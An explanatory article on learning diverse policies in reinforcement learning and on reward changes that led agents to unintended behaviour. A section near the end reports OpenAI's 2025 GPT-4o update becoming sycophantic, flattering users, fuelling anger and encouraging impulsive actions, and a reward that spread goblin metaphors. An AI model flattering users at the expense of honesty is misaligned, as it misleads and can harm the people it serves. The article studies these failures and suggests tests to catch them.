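Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, search for the most diverse set of policies in which each one earns at least a chosen fraction of the best return, such as 90%. The first policy trains only on the task, and the others must earn the chosen fraction of its current return.

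Each of the other policies has its own weight, a Lagrange multiplier, which balances task reward against diversity. The algorithm gradually shifts this weight towards the task when the policy drops below the bar, and back towards diversity when the policy is above it. SMERL instead switches the whole bonus on or off at the bar.

DOMiNO measures diversity as the distance between policies' average body features, such as joint positions and velocities, and pushes each policy away from its nearest neighbour. If the only feature is the height of the left foot, and it averages 0.3 for one policy and 0.1 for the other, the first policy gets a bonus of 0.2 times its foot height and the second is penalised 0.2 times its own, so the gap widens. Unlike a discriminator's bonus, this one keeps growing after the policies are easy to tell apart. A variant stops the push at a distance the designer chooses.

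In a task that only required a two-legged walker to stand, DOMiNO found ten policies above a 90% bar. They included standing on both legs, standing on either leg with the other raised forwards or backwards, standing with the legs apart, and stamping. The task comes from the DeepMind Control Suite, whose rewards already have plateaus, so it didn't need an added cap. Lowering the bar produced more diverse sets, as expected, since more policies then count as near-optimal.

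Zahavy and colleagues also tried SMERL's on-off rule with DOMiNO's measure of diversity, changing only how return and diversity were balanced. The on-off rule could match DOMiNO's own method when tuned carefully, but many settings gave worse combinations of return and diversity. The bonus weight that worked best for ten policies gave no diversity for sets of other sizes. A fixed weighted sum of the two rewards tended to produce either good but similar policies or diverse but poor ones.

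DOMiNO trains its policies together, but a designer can also train them one at a time and require each to differ from the earlier ones. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves that this greedy approach can match the total return of joint training if the designer halves the required distance between policies. The proof assumes that each round finds the best policy available, which training on a robot can't guarantee.

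### What a diversity score measures

To compare methods, Osa and colleagues use a score that Parker-Holder and colleagues proposed in 2020. It first describes each policy by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then calculates how similar each pair of policies is:

$$k = e^{-d^2/(2h^2)}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two embeddings and $h$ is a length scale that the researcher chooses. Identical policies have a similarity of 1, and very different ones a similarity near 0. The score is the determinant of the table of similarities. For two policies, this is

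$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & k \\ k & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - k^2 = 1 - e^{-d^2/h^2}$$

| Distance between the two policies | Similarity $k$ | Score $1 - k^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Half of $h$ | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Equal to $h$ | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Twice $h$ | 0.14 | 0.98 |

The score depends heavily on $h$. Two policies that score 0.79 would score 0.32 if the researcher doubled $h$, even if their behaviour stayed the same.

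For more than two policies, the determinant is zero if any two are identical, however different the others are, and adding a policy can never raise it. A walker that has learned exactly two gaits, a hop and a two-legged walk, would score zero if the researcher sampled nine latent values, because some would have to repeat a gait. The score suits an agent whose gait varies smoothly with $z$ better than one with a few distinct gaits, even though the second kind may be just as useful after damage.

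#### LTD3's scores

The table gives Osa and colleagues' results for the capped tasks. Three of the comparison methods give the agent a discriminator bonus whatever its return. They build on DIAYN, an earlier method for learning distinguishable behaviours without a task reward.

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTD3 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
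| SMERL | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.44 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| SAC with a state bonus | 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 0.06 |
| TD3 with a state bonus | 0.35 | 0.13 | below 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| TD3 with a state-and-action bonus | 0.24 | 0.21 | below 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The last two rows show the effects of LTD3's two changes separately. Giving the discriminator the action raised the score on three bodies and lowered it on Walker2d. Adjusting the actor directly, instead of using a bonus, raised the score on all five, usually by more than the first change did. These scores are averages with large spreads; LTD3's Hopper score, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.33.

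The score favours LTD3 because Osa and colleagues embed each policy by its actions. LTD3 trains policies to differ in their actions, while SMERL trains them to differ in the states they visit. A policy could reveal $z$ just by adding a small twitch to its torques, which would barely reduce most of the capped rewards. Osa and colleagues' pictures show that LTD3 did more than this. Its hopper bent or straightened each part of its leg as $z$ changed, and its walker shifted gradually from hopping to walking.

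#### High scores for poor behaviour

The score does not measure return, so three walkers, one that falls forwards, one that falls backwards and one that stands still, could score higher than three that all walk well.

On Humanoid, SMERL scored higher for diversity than LTD3, although its policies, as mentioned earlier, didn't walk in any meaningful way. Osa and Harada report more extreme cases from CLUE, a method other researchers designed for learning from expert demonstrations. On recordings of expert hopping, CLUE scored 0.99 for diversity but earned about 40% of the best return. Osa and Harada print a diversity score in grey when the method's return is at least 20 percentage points below the best. Plotting diversity against return, as Zahavy and colleagues do, gives the reader more information than a cut-off.

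Fu and colleagues show that a diversity measure can also mislead when all the policies are optimal. In a five-by-five grid, an agent must get from the top left corner to the bottom right. Two of the routes zigzag along the diagonal and look alike, while a third follows the edge. One measure based on actions puts the two diagonal routes 2.6 apart, but puts a diagonal route only 1 from the edge route, because the two diagonal routes turn at different moments. A measure based on the distance between the states visited puts the diagonal routes 2.8 apart and a diagonal route 4.9 from the edge route, which agrees with how similar the routes look to a person. In a football simulation, a player who stands far from the ball and acts at random can raise an action-based score without affecting the team's strategy.

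Averaging over an episode loses information too. A leg that makes slow, wide swings and one that makes quick, narrow swings can have the same average angle. Fu and colleagues recommend measuring the distances between individual states and then averaging those distances.

#### Comparing scores between papers

Osa and colleagues' walker scored 0.79 for diversity, while Osa and Harada's method scored 0.22 when it learned from expert recordings of similar walkers. The first paper embeds policies by their actions and the second by the average state they visit, so the distances behind the two scores have different units. The gap therefore doesn't show that learning from recordings lost most of the diversity.

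Even the first paper's embedding is unclear. Its formula appears to describe a policy by its average action. Walker2d has six motors with torques between −1 and 1, so two average actions can be at most 4.9 apart. With the stated length scale of 100, two policies could then score at most 0.0024, and a larger set could not score higher. A score of 0.79 is possible only if the embedding has many more entries, presumably the actions a policy takes in many states. The number of states would then affect the score as much as $h$ does.

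### Tests on disturbed and altered robots

A more direct test of variety is whether it helps when something goes wrong. Kumar and colleagues gave SMERL five latent values, then put obstacles up to 0.6 high in the way of the cheetah, walker and hopper, pushed a joint for a few steps, or switched off some of the motors for up to 100 steps. They ran each policy once, then ran the one with the highest return five more times to measure its performance. The extra runs matter because the highest of five noisy returns tends to overestimate how well that policy performs.

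Averaged over three training runs, SMERL did at least as well as SAC with one policy or five for every combination of body and disturbance type. Five SAC policies without a diversity bonus also beat a single one in every case except the cheetah with an obstacle, so part of the benefit comes from having several policies to try. The remaining gap between SMERL and five SAC policies is better evidence that diversity helps. When the disturbances were large, all the methods usually failed. Giving the diversity bonus at all times worked better than SMERL for walkers with failed motors, and somewhat better for walkers facing obstacles.

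One hopper training run shows how a spare gait can help. The table gives each SMERL policy's return when a force pushed the hopper backwards.

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 664 | 658 | 613 | 630 | 631 |
| 50 | 668 | 618 | 602 | 623 | 632 |
| 70 | 376 | 585 | 618 | 612 | 630 |
| 90 | 191 | 547 | 633 | 605 | 635 |

Policy 1 performed best when the hopper was undisturbed, but it lost most of its return at the largest force in the table, while policy 5 lost none. An ordinary agent that had learned only policy 1 would have had no alternative. The cheetah with an obstacle is a less useful test because policy 5 was best at every obstacle height and would have been the natural choice anyway.

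These results have some weaknesses. Kumar and colleagues chose the tolerance and bonus weight by testing on a cheetah with an obstacle 0.2 high, which is also one of the conditions in the final comparison. They tuned two of the competing methods this way too. Their graphs show only half a standard deviation on each side of the average, which makes the results look more certain than the usual, wider bands would.

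DOMiNO's tests are larger. Zahavy and colleagues trained each method 20 times, chose its settings from results on the undisturbed task, and gave it ten policies. They tried each policy ten times in a changed environment, then ran the best one another 40 times. DOMiNO matched an ordinary agent when the change was small and earned about 1.5 to 2 times as much reward under some large changes. The comparison also included a set of ten policies trained without a diversity bonus, so DOMiNO's advantage over that set did not come from having more policies to try.

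#### Walkers with altered legs

Osa and colleagues permanently shortened the lower part of one of the walker's legs, and in two of the four tests they also moved the other leg's knee up or down. Each method had 25 episodes to find a good latent value. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the return over five training runs.

| Altered body | LTD3, separate values of $z$ | SMERL, separate values of $z$ | LTD3, continuous $z$ | SMERL, continuous $z$ |
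|---|---|---|---|---|
| First leg short | 1,520 ± 948 | 803 ± 197 | 1,361 ± 1,041 | 664 ± 305 |
| Second leg short | 1,685 ± 964 | 1,051 ± 665 | 1,585 ± 876 | 657 ± 504 |
| First leg short, other knee low | 804 ± 953 | 510 ± 355 | 361 ± 112 | 389 ± 237 |
| Second leg short, other knee high | 1,091 ± 783 | 874 ± 453 | 800 ± 566 | 721 ± 424 |

LTD3 has the higher average in seven of the eight comparisons. Osa and colleagues describe its advantage as statistically significant, but if the spreads in the table are across the five training runs, none of the eight differences is significant at the 5% level in a standard two-sided t-test. The comparisons also share the same trained policies, so a higher average in seven of them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

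Osa and colleagues explain that a run does well if it happens to have learned a gait that suits the altered body. Judging by the large spreads, LTD3 learned such a gait in some runs but not in others. A designer who needs a reliable spare gait would care more about the worst of the five runs than about the average.

More diversity didn't always help. Increasing the always-on bonus for SAC raised the walker's diversity score from 0.01 to 0.09, but the walkers then earned almost no reward in the tests with separate latent values. Osa and colleagues conclude that an agent needs gaits that are varied and also work well.

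Some researchers seek robustness without variety. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewards an agent for making its whole sequence of states and actions predictable, which leads to regular, repetitive gaits. These resist noise and changes in the body's dynamics better than ordinary gaits do, although the agent has no set of policies to search when something changes. The paper compares this method with SAC and with other methods that favour simple behaviour. A test against SMERL or DOMiNO would show whether one steady gait can replace several different ones or only helps with smaller changes.

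### Learning several gaits from recordings

Osa and Harada train their agents only on recordings, which don't include the latent value that produced each step. Their method, DiveOff, therefore has to group the steps by style of movement while learning to imitate the better steps.

The method alternates between training the policy and updating its estimates of $z$. It trains the policy with the estimates held fixed, copying the recorded actions and giving more weight to those that led to better results than expected. It then updates the estimates to match each recorded step with a value of $z$ for which the critic gives the action a high score. An extra term encourages different values of $z$ to produce different actions.

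Osa and Harada made the recordings with LTD3 on the capped tasks. On the expert recordings, DiveOff earned between 81% and 97% of the best return, depending on the body. Its diversity score was 0.88 for Hopper and 0.77 for HalfCheetah, but only 0.22 for Walker2d and 0.09 for Ant. But pictures of one trained walker show it hopping on one leg for one value of $z$ and walking on two for another, so some runs can produce two useful gaits even when the average score is low.

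Reducing the learning rate for the part of the method that finds styles also produced a trade-off for the hopper. It raised the return from 81% to 96% of the best but halved the diversity score, from 0.88 to 0.44. For HalfCheetah, the same change left the return at 97% and slightly raised the diversity score.

Osa and Harada then tested the hoppers on two altered bodies, one with a lower knee and one with a longer top section. They report that the results correlate with the diversity scores. The next table compares DiveOff with a simpler variant that learns the styles without information about how good each action is.

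| Recordings | Variant | Diversity score | Return with low knee | Return with long top section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Simpler | 0.28 | 1,375 | 1,363 |
| Expert | Full | 0.88 | 765 | 1,401 |
| Medium and expert | Simpler | 0.31 | 1,950 | 1,949 |
| Medium and expert | Full | 0.88 | 1,893 | 989 |
| Medium | Simpler | 0.45 | 1,627 | 1,652 |
| Medium | Full | 0.79 | 1,359 | 1,860 |
| Earlier training | Simpler | 0.00 | 1,780 | 1,958 |
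| Earlier training | Full | 0.02 | 1,594 | 1,942 |

The less diverse variant did better in six of the eight comparisons. Hoppers with a diversity score of zero were among the best, and their 1,958 points on the longer body nearly equal the best return on the original body. Across all sixteen combinations of method and recordings, including those for the two other methods tested, the correlation between the diversity score and the average return on the two altered bodies is about −0.6.

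The results don't support using the diversity score as a stand-in for the ability to adapt, but they don't show that variety is harmful either. The sixteen results aren't independent, many have large spreads, and the recordings differ in ways other than variety. Recordings from earlier in training include more stumbles and recoveries, which may teach a single policy to cope with an unfamiliar body. The simpler variant also earned more than the full one on the original body when both learned from expert recordings.

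### What the cap itself contributed

The papers on SMERL, LTD3 and DiveOff all cap the speed reward, and none of them compares the same algorithm with and without the cap. Their results therefore show what a diversity method can do on a modified task, but not how much of the diversity comes from the cap.

Osa and Harada come closest to a comparison. They used an upper bound on entropy to measure how widely the states in each set of recordings were spread, and compared their own sets with the standard sets for the uncapped tasks. Higher values mean a wider spread, and values can be negative because the states are continuous.

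| Body | Expert, capped with LTD3 | Expert, standard | Earlier training, capped with LTD3 | Earlier training, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 5.97 | −5.77 | 8.41 | 12.65 |
| Hopper | 1.76 | −2.29 | 6.31 | 6.88 |
| HalfCheetah | 13.73 | 1.34 | 18.93 | 14.11 |

The capped expert sets are much more varied than the standard ones, but the cap was only one of several differences. LTD3 trains for diversity, and Osa and Harada pooled five training runs and sampled latent values at random. Any of these could have widened the spread under the original reward too. Osa and Harada also discarded low-return episodes from the expert and medium sets, which probably narrowed the spread. For Walker2d and Hopper, the standard recordings from earlier in training are more varied than their capped counterparts, so a wide range of states doesn't require a cap. Nor does it require good gaits, since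 an agent that is still learning falls in many different ways.

The altered-leg tests can't isolate the cap's effect because every walker trained with the cap. Osa and colleagues used the original, uncapped reward both to score these tests and to choose the best latent value, so between two gaits that cope equally well with a short leg, the procedure picks the faster one. Falling probably affected the scores more than speed did. An unaltered walker moving at 2 metres per second would earn about 3,000 points in a full episode, but the best average in these tests was 1,685.

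Other results show that capping the reward isn't enough to make an agent find several behaviours. SAC with an always-on diversity bonus trained on the same capped tasks as LTD3 but scored 0.01 on Walker2d. HalfCheetah is the clearest case, because all gaits that stay above the cap earn exactly the same capped reward. LTD3 scored 0.68 there and SMERL scored below 0.01. SMERL's agents may never have come within 10% of the best return, in which case they would have received no diversity bonus.

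A cap also doesn't seem necessary for some variety in behaviour. Kumar and colleagues' walkers probably seldom reached their cap, yet the five policies still responded differently to the same push.

A direct test would train LTD3 on the original and the capped walker rewards, with the same seeds and settings, and then score both groups of agents under both rewards. The researchers should measure diversity among gaits that reach the same minimum speed, because otherwise a set of uncapped walkers could appear diverse just by moving at different speeds. They should also try several strengths of the diversity term. Without a cap, each extra metre per second adds a point per step, so a strength that produces varied gaits under the capped reward may be too weak under the original one.

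## Reward changes that altered what agents learned

Nobody has isolated how much a speed cap changes what walkers learn, but the effects of some other reward changes are easier to see. In each case below, a designer chose or changed a reward for a sensible reason, and the agent learned something the designer didn't want. Later methods have replaced those used for the 1998 bicycle and the 2015 Atari agents, but both cases show the problem simply.

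### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and, at the same time, learn to ride it to a goal. A beginner that keeps falling over will rarely reach a distant goal by chance, so it learns little from a reward for arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm included a reward for riding towards the goal, which gives the agent guidance on the way. They did not penalise riding away, and the bicycle went round in circles near its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They explained, in a passage Klassen quotes, that the reward function rewarded circling.

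If the bonus was proportional to the distance gained, a bicycle circling with a radius of 20 metres would earn it for getting 40 metres closer to a distant goal on each lap, with no penalty for moving 40 metres away again. A lap is 126 metres long, so circling would earn the bonus at about a third of the rate of a straight ride. But circling could eventually earn more of the bonus in total, because it can go on for ever and the straight ride ends at the goal.

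Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with the goal beyond the right end. The agent loses 1 point for every step except the one into the goal, which earns 100. The table shows the effect of adding 3 points for each step to the right between positions, and then of also subtracting 3 for each step to the left.

| Reward | Step right | Step left | One step right and back | Straight to the goal from the left end |
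|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| Bonus for moving right | 2 | −1 | 1 | 106 |
| Bonus and matching penalty | 2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

With the bonus alone, stepping right and then back earns a point, so without discounting the agent can collect unlimited reward by never reaching the goal. A discount factor of 0.99 would hide this fault, because going straight to the goal is then worth about 103 points and shuttling forever only about 51. At 0.999, shuttling is worth more, at about 501 points compared with about 106 for going straight.

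The matching penalty makes the bonus potential-based, the remedy that Ng and colleagues published a year after the bicycle paper.

### Clipped scores in Atari games

DQN, an agent that Mnih and colleagues presented in 2015, learned to play a wide range of Atari video games with the same settings for every game. The obvious reward is the increase in score at each step, but the sizes differ enormously. In Pong a player wins or loses one point at a time, while in Ms. Pac-Man eating a single ghost can earn 1,600. Mnih and colleagues therefore clipped the rewards:

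$$r_{\text{clipped}} = \max(-1,\, \min(r,\, 1))$$

Reward clipping in Atari is the same operation as the speed cap, with a lower limit added. A designer caps speed so that the faster gaits earn equal reward, but in Atari the equal rewards were a side effect of making training stable.

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, explain why large rewards cause trouble. The network learns to predict returns, and doubling the returns quadruples the training updates to its lower layers. With raw scores, the typical update in some games was more than a million times larger than in others. No single learning rate suits all of them, because the updates are far too small in some games or far too large in others. Clipping reduced the range to a factor of almost 10,000.

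Most scoring events in these games are worth at least one point, so clipping turns the reward into a count of scoring events. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that in Ms. Pac-Man a pellet earns 25 points and a ghost earns between 100 and 1,600. The most valuable ghost is worth as much as 64 pellets in the game but only one after clipping, so an agent trained on clipped rewards has no reason to chase it if two pellets are closer.

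#### Removing the clip

Their alternative, Pop-Art, leaves the rewards alone and rescales what the network has to predict. The algorithm keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the target returns $Y$, and trains the network on

$$\tilde Y = \frac{Y - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Changing $\mu$ or $\sigma$ would change all the network's predictions, so the algorithm adjusts the last layer to cancel the effect. Suppose $\mu$ is 50, $\sigma$ is 10 and the network outputs 2 for some state, which represents a return of $50 + 10 \times 2 = 70$. If a run of high scores moves $\mu$ to 60 and $\sigma$ to 20, the output has to become 0.5, because $60 + 20 \times 0.5$ is also 70.

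van Hasselt and colleagues tested this adjustment on a small prediction task in which one target in every thousand was at least 64 times larger than the rest. Rescaling without the adjustment left large errors on the ordinary targets after each big one, and Pop-Art did much better. In Atari, it narrowed the range of typical update sizes to a factor of about 20.

A later experiment compared two versions of Double DQN, an improved DQN, on 57 games. One used clipped rewards and the other used raw rewards with Pop-Art. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with clipped rewards valued ghosts no more than pellets, while the agent with raw rewards learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

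In Time Pilot, the unclipped agent, which trained on the real score, did worse than the clipped one. It learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which happened to be safer and to score more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that the discount factor of 0.99 is partly responsible, since it limits both agents to rewards within a dozen or so seconds.

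The unclipped agent did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference was only 0.4% in its favour. Scores in individual games changed far more, rising sharply in Centipede and Gopher and falling substantially in Video Pinball and Star Gunner.

#### Later work on reward scale

Raw rewards became more practical after 2016. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) describes a single agent that learned all 57 games at once. With Pop-Art, its median score was 110% of a human player's when rewards were clipped and 101% when they were raw. Without Pop-Art, the same agent barely reached 60% with clipped rewards and fell to almost zero with raw ones.

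Another method, target compression, shrinks large returns without making them all equal. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) reports that Pop-Art did significantly worse than target compression in an agent whose training data contained high rewards from the start. Pop-Art's running averages may have adapted too slowly to prevent some early updates from doing severe damage. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), target compression then became the dominant way to handle raw Atari rewards.

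Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best, but it can still stop an agent from learning. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) gives results for A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on a simple game called Catch.

| Rewards multiplied by | A2C | A2C with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

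Pop-Art rescued the agent when rewards were too large, but not when they were too small.

### The survival bonus at three sizes

Reda and colleagues tested how changing the survival bonus affected what agents learned in a version of Walker2d that runs on the PyBullet physics simulator. They trained ten agents with each of three bonuses. With the default bonus of 1, agents learned to walk. Without a bonus, discovering a basic gait was too difficult, and training tended to settle on falling forward. With a bonus of 5, agents learned to balance without ever taking a step.

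A rough calculation helps explain the three results. Elsewhere in the paper, walkers with the default settings average 2,459 points per episode. If they stay up for all 1,000 steps and this figure includes the bonus, they earn 2.46 points per step, with 1 from the bonus and 1.46 from everything else. The table uses these numbers and the experiments' discount factor of 0.99. Its fourth column shows how long a walker at that speed must stay upright to earn more than one that stands still forever.

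| Bonus | Standing, per step | Walking, per step | Steps needed to beat standing | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.46 | 1 | falls forward |
| 1 | 1 | 2.46 | 52 | walks |
| 5 | 5 | 6.46 | 148 | stands still |

With a bonus of 5, a trained walker still earns more than an agent that stands still, so standing is not the optimal policy. But an agent that has learned to stand must first get through many clumsy attempts at walking, and an attempt has to last about two and a half seconds to earn more than standing. With a bonus of 1, less than a second is enough. With no bonus, standing earns nothing, so even a forward lurch that ends in a fall is an improvement, because the fall loses only future rewards that the agent hasn't yet learned to earn.

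Reda and colleagues ran into the same problem when they let the agent choose target angles for the joints instead of torques. One fixed set of angles is enough to hold a standing pose, so the agent soon learned to stand and collect the bonus. They solved this without changing the reward, by starting the walker in a wider range of poses for the first 180,000 steps. After it had learned a basic gait, they went back to the usual starting pose.

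They also tested every agent without the survival bonus, whichever bonus it had trained with. Otherwise, a walker that stood still for a whole episode with a bonus of 5 would have scored 5,000 points, about twice as many as the default agents that could walk.

### A robot that dived onto its head

Smith and colleagues' four-legged robot learned to dive because they at first rewarded forward speed measured along its own body. That measure is reasonable on level ground because it works whichever way the robot faces.

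The fix was to project the forward velocity onto the ground plane. A designer can do this by taking the speed along the robot's body and keeping only its horizontal part, or by taking the robot's whole velocity and discarding the vertical part. The table compares the two calculations for a robot that falls straight down at 1 metre per second.

| Nose-down angle | Speed along the body | Horizontal part of that speed | Robot's actual horizontal speed |
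|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Using the whole velocity completely removes the reward for falling, while the other version still partly rewards a fall at moderate angles. In the published set-up, an episode also ends when the robot tilts by more than 30 degrees, which limits what it could gain from falling under either version.

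The measurement may not have been the only cause. Under the published reward, a robot that stands still earns half a point per step at 20 steps per second, or 10 points per second. A half-second dive could earn at most 10 points in total, so a robot that correctly predicted the end of the episode would stand instead. Either the reward in those early experiments was different, or the robot hadn't yet learned how much reward it would lose by falling.

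Smith and colleagues also gave the robot no reward whenever none of its feet touched the ground. They sometimes had to carry it back into the training area while training continued, and it might otherwise have earned reward for the speed at which somebody carried it. The rule presumably also withholds reward during the moments of a gait when all four feet are in the air, as in a gallop. A designer who wanted several gaits would have to find another way to detect lifting.

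### User ratings and GPT-4o

Companies also use reinforcement learning to train language models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals affect what the model learns.

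In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to make better use of feedback. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

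OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal from user ratings probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger, because such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The company had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

Harmless-looking changes can combine in this way. In an invented example, suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while each new signal scores the candid answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.8.

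| Weights | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Main signal 0.8, one new signal 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Main signal 0.6, two new signals 0.2 each | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The candid answer still scores higher when only one of the new signals is added. When both are added, the flattering answer scores higher, partly because the new signals favour it and partly because the main signal then has less weight.

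OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights or a comparison of models trained with and without the new signal, and it calls its diagnosis an early assessment. A few days earlier, in a shorter statement titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said it focused too much on short-term feedback. The two explanations are compatible, since a rating of a single answer records how the user felt at that moment.

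#### How the problem got through testing

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the release, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

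The user trial was a poor check on this reward because the trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that learns in training to earn good ratings by agreeing with people will tend to earn them in the trial too. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside commentary, argues that relying on such ratings and trials will push models towards sycophancy in general.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when user trials look good.

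In a later case, less serious but easier to measure, a reward signal used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of goblins rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many as a response in another style. The habit also spread to the other styles through a feedback loop in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words.

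### Warning signs and checks

A high score means little if the new reward term contributes to it. The standing walker scores very well when the survival bonus counts, and a sycophantic model can do well in a trial based on user ratings. The remedy is to evaluate the agent without the new term, on data not used in training. Testers could measure how far a walker travels before falling. They could ask a language model the same question twice, stating opposite opinions, and count how often it agrees with both.

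Another sign is that the agent can earn the new reward repeatedly without making progress, or while failing. A designer can check for this on paper by adding up the rewards for a loop back to the starting point, for standing still and for a fall. Checking the loop would have revealed the problem with the bicycle's bonus, and checking the fall would have revealed the one with the robot's speed measurement, if the designer had calculated the speed exactly as the code did.

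Reward clipping in Atari games needs a different check, because circling and idling weren't the problem. A designer would list pairs of events that the old reward valued differently and see which pairs the new reward values equally. Eating a ghost and eating a pellet would have been an obvious pair to check. The designer would also need to look at each game's results, since a median change of 0.4% doesn't show that the agent has started hunting ghosts.

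People watching an agent may notice a fault that no existing test measures. OpenAI's expert testers had a vague sense that something was wrong with GPT-4o, and its employees noticed GPT-5.5's tendency to mention goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, its coding tool. A vague complaint is therefore a reason to build a specific test for the behaviour before release.

When several changes go in together, a designer should test each one alone, then test the full set, then remove one change at a time. In the invented example above, removing either new signal makes the candid answer score highest again, which would show that the combination is at fault. This takes an extra training run for each change, which is cheap for a simulated hopper but expensive for a large language model. Finding the cause late is expensive too, because the next model may already be in training, as GPT-5.5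 was when OpenAI traced the goblins to their source.

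## What is learned when several behaviours earn the same reward

Two training runs with the same code and reward can produce different gaits because each run has its own random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the agent's first random movements. This is probably why LTD3's walkers coped well with a shortened leg in some runs and badly in others. The capped reward did not favour the runs that happened to learn a suitable gait.

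Policies from a single run can differ just as much. Kumar and colleagues pushed one of the cheetah's joints with increasing force and recorded the return of each of the five policies. The reward is minus the distance to a goal, so returns closer to zero are better.

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
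| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 700 | −1,047 | −952 | −770 | −1,759 | −914 |

A designer could not have predicted from the undisturbed returns alone how the policies would perform when pushed. With no push, the returns of policies 4 and 5 differ by less than 5 points, but at a force of 300 they differ by more than 800. Policy 3 is the worst of the five when undisturbed and the best at forces of 500 and 700. It also does better at 500 than at 300, so the returns are probably noisy.

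A task is underspecified when several policies do about equally well in training but behave differently elsewhere. The reward can't determine which of them the agent learns, so that depends on the starting weights, on what the agent happens to try, and on how easy each behaviour is to learn.

### How training settles a tie

Many algorithms strengthen a behaviour when it earns more than average, so a behaviour that the agent tries often also gains strength often. In a simple case, the agent picks behaviour $i$ with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$, where $\theta_i$ is a score that training adjusts. The average update is

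$$\Delta\theta_i \propto p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for that behaviour and $\bar r$ is the agent's current average reward.

Suppose an untrained walker hops in 10% of its attempts, walks on two legs in 5% and falls over in the other 85%. Hopping and walking each earn a reward of 1, and falling earns 0. The table shows what happens if training follows the average update in small steps.

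| Attempts without a fall | Hops | Walks on two legs |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 38% | 12% |
| 90% | 79% | 11% |
| 99% | 95% | 4% |

At the start, the hop is twice as common as the walk. By the time the walker falls in only 1% of its attempts, the hop is more than 20 times as common, although the two gaits have always earned the same reward. Once the falls stop, every behaviour earns exactly the average reward, so the updates stop and the walk stays rare.

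A gait that is easier for a beginner has a similar early advantage. If an untrained agent succeeds more often at hopping than at walking on two legs, it earns more of its early reward from hopping, even if a skilled agent could do both equally well.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of process "rich-get-richer". Geodesic is interested in language models, which have already learned a great deal from text and examples before reinforcement learning begins. If early habits grow in this way, a developer has to consider the model's tendencies before reinforcement learning as well as the reward.

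Traits that earn nothing can also spread, if they happen to occur alongside something that does. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such traits in language models with the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how gene frequencies change under selection. In its simplest form,

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

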